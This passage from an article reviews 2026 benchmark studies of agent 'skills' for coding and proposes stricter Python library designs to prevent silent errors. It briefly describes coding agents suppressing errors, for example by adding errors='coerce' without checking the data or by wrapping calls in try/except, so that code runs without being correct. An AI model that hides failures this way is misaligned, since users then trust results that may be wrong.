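These results are relevant to silent errors because the study also recorded how often a run finished without an execution error. For Claude Code on general visualisation, that rate was 97.9% without the skill and 95.8% with it. The score still rose by 11 points, so the skill must have improved the agent's images rather than preventing crashes. On the unknown objects, Codex's score rose even though its completion rate fell from 92.6% to 80.3%.

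The developers of Starsim, a Python library for modelling disease, wrote an exam for agents, marked the answers with unit tests, and reported the results in a SciPy talk, *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70% alone and 91% with a set of skills and two MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. With a two-minute limit, the skills and servers raised its score from 13% to 65%. The results don't separate the effect of the skills from that of the servers. The exam may also favour the skills, since the developers based both on Starsim's documentation.

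### Skills that did nothing or did harm

Skills for everyday programming have a much weaker record. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering, each on ten tasks written for a real project where the skill should have helped. Four combinations of model and harness tried every task once with the skill and once without, for 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed was 76.9% with the skill and 76.6% without.

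Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two did significant harm and 92 had no significant effect. With 98 tests at the 5% level, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so the six mean little as a group. The most convincing result is for a skill covering viper, a library that reads a program's settings. It raised the score by 17.7 points and helped with all four combinations. Although the tasks expected agents to use viper, in half the runs without the skill they wrote their own code instead.

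The most harmful skill lowered the score by 17.0 points. The agents followed its templates even where they conflicted with the task instructions. In some runs, this led them to put required files in the wrong place, which is the kind of error another skill would prevent.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, found that adding skills to prompts slightly reduced models' average success in web development. They matched 31 skills with 50 projects and put the text of the relevant skill in the prompt. The share of tasks solved within two attempts fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points across four models, while token use rose by at least 72%.

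To find out why, they replaced each skill with an irrelevant one of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4, the irrelevant text accounted for 3.3 of the 4.2 points lost, so most of the harm came from the longer prompt. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the irrelevant text made little difference, and the relevant skill's content seemed to mislead the models. An agent that opens a skill only when it needs one would avoid some of the harm from longer prompts, but not the harm from misleading content.

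A skill that works with one agent may fail with another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some agents struggled to follow a procedure that a skill recommended and would have done better with their own method.

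### When the agent has to find the skill

In most of these comparisons, a person had already picked out the right skill. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, took that help away in stages, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of about 34,000 public skills. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| How the agent got its skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
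| Told to load the skills written for the task | 55.4% |
| Had those skills but chose which to load | 51.2% |
| Had those skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5% |
| Searched a collection that included them | 40.1% |
| Searched a collection without them | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Even when the agent had only the right skills, it loaded all of them in just 49% of runs. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in the fifth condition than with no skills.

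Liu and colleagues also think some of the skills in *SkillsBench* come close to giving away the answer. One task asks which days a river flooded. Its three skills supply the call that downloads water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues say they screened out skills containing task-specific solutions. Expertise is hard to distinguish from an answer here, because the right call and data source are what an agent may misremember.

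In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure directly how much agents lose by having to search for a skill. They will compare agents given no skill, a skill chosen by a person, or a library of skills to search, using eleven models in each of four harnesses. The benchmark has four research tasks so far, from materials science and biology. The published version describes the method but has no results yet.

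Skills need upkeep as well. If the user upgrades a library and nobody updates the skill, its instructions for the old pinned version lead to outdated calls. A skill can also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* recommends testing agents without the skill from time to time, since a model that passes unaided no longer needs it.

### Errors from the library itself

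A library that rejects a bad call protects every agent that runs the call, including agents that never open a skill or a page of documentation. *To See is Not to Master* gives an example. To find the zeros in an array, a small model wrote `ndonnx.where(y == 0)`. The same call is valid in NumPy and returns the positions of the zeros, which is probably where the model learned it. But ndonnx also requires the values to use where the condition is true and where it is false, so it stopped with an error that named both missing arguments. A coding agent could have corrected the call from that message.

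The evidence for stricter libraries is mostly indirect. Misra and colleagues found that models usually did better when they could run their code and see the errors. Kassis and colleagues cite a re-analysis of a cybersecurity study, which found that skills had little benefit and proposed that strictly checked tool output can provide the same correction. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to give agents a strict and a lenient version of the same library and count the wrong results.

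**Unknown arguments.** The smoothing function from earlier examples accepts `win=3` and ignores it. Its developer could delete `**options` from the signature, and Python would then reject the call, as it rejects DataFusion's invented `exists_ok`. If the function has to pass some options on to another function, it can check them first:

```python
def smooth(values, window=5, **options):
    unknown = set(options) - {"edges"}
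    if unknown:
        raise TypeError(f"smooth() does not accept {sorted(unknown)}; "
                        "it accepts window and edges")
```

The message includes the valid names, so the agent doesn't have to look them up.

Raising an error for a useless argument breaks existing programs that pass one, including programs whose results were fine. It also inconveniences people who switch between functions with different options, which is why Virtanen preferred a warning for SciPy's solvers. A developer can issue a warning for a release or two before raising an error. That gives human users time to fix their code, but an agent may overlook the warning.

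**Consequential choices.** A developer can remove a default and make the caller choose:

```python
def std(values, *, divisor):    # "n" or "n-1"
    ...
```

Calling `std(values)` now raises an error about the missing `divisor`. An agent that hadn't considered the divisor has to pick one, and a reviewer can see which it picked. The agent may still pick the wrong one to make the error go away. How often agents would choose correctly is unknown, but a trial with a handful of similar functions could measure it.

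Removing a default breaks every existing call that relied on it. People exploring their data also want short commands to work, and few would accept a version of `sort_values` that made them fill in all eight arguments. Removing defaults makes most sense in a new library, for the few arguments that can change a conclusion and have no value that suits most users.

Established libraries have less disruptive options. A t-test function could include the name of the test, "Welch" or "Student", in its result. A library can also reject contradictory settings, such as scikit-learn's `alpha` alongside a non-default `C`. An error there would affect few programs, and those programs already contain a setting that does nothing.

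**Output paths.** When pandas' `to_csv` writes a file, it returns `None`. A function that saves a file could instead return the full path:

```python
written = save_table(ranked, "ranked.csv")
# "/home/ana/shop/ranked.csv"
```

If the next step opens `written`, the agent doesn't have to remember the current folder or guess the number of Ultralytics' latest results folder. Few existing programs depend on getting `None` back, so this is probably the least disruptive of the four changes. The function must raise an error if it fails to write the file, because otherwise the path could point to an older version.

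**Substituted values.** The pandas function `to_numeric` converts text to numbers. By default, `pd.to_numeric(["12", "n/a"])` raises an error. A caller who wants a substitution instead must explicitly pass `errors="coerce"`, which replaces "n/a" with a missing value that is skipped when an average is calculated later.

Strictness is a nuisance when one bad entry in a million stops an overnight job. It also gives agents a reason to suppress errors. An agent that gets the `to_numeric` error can add `errors="coerce"` without looking at the data, or wrap the call in the kind of `try`/`except` block that Parris found more often in AI-written code. A stricter library could therefore lead to more hidden substitutions, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

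Some programs are too old or too widely used to change. If TALYS began to return a non-zero status after a fatal error, scripts that now continue after such errors would stop. A wrapper, like the scripts in Lei's skills, can apply the stricter rules for agents and leave the program unchanged for everyone else. Somebody then has to test the wrapper against each new version of the program.
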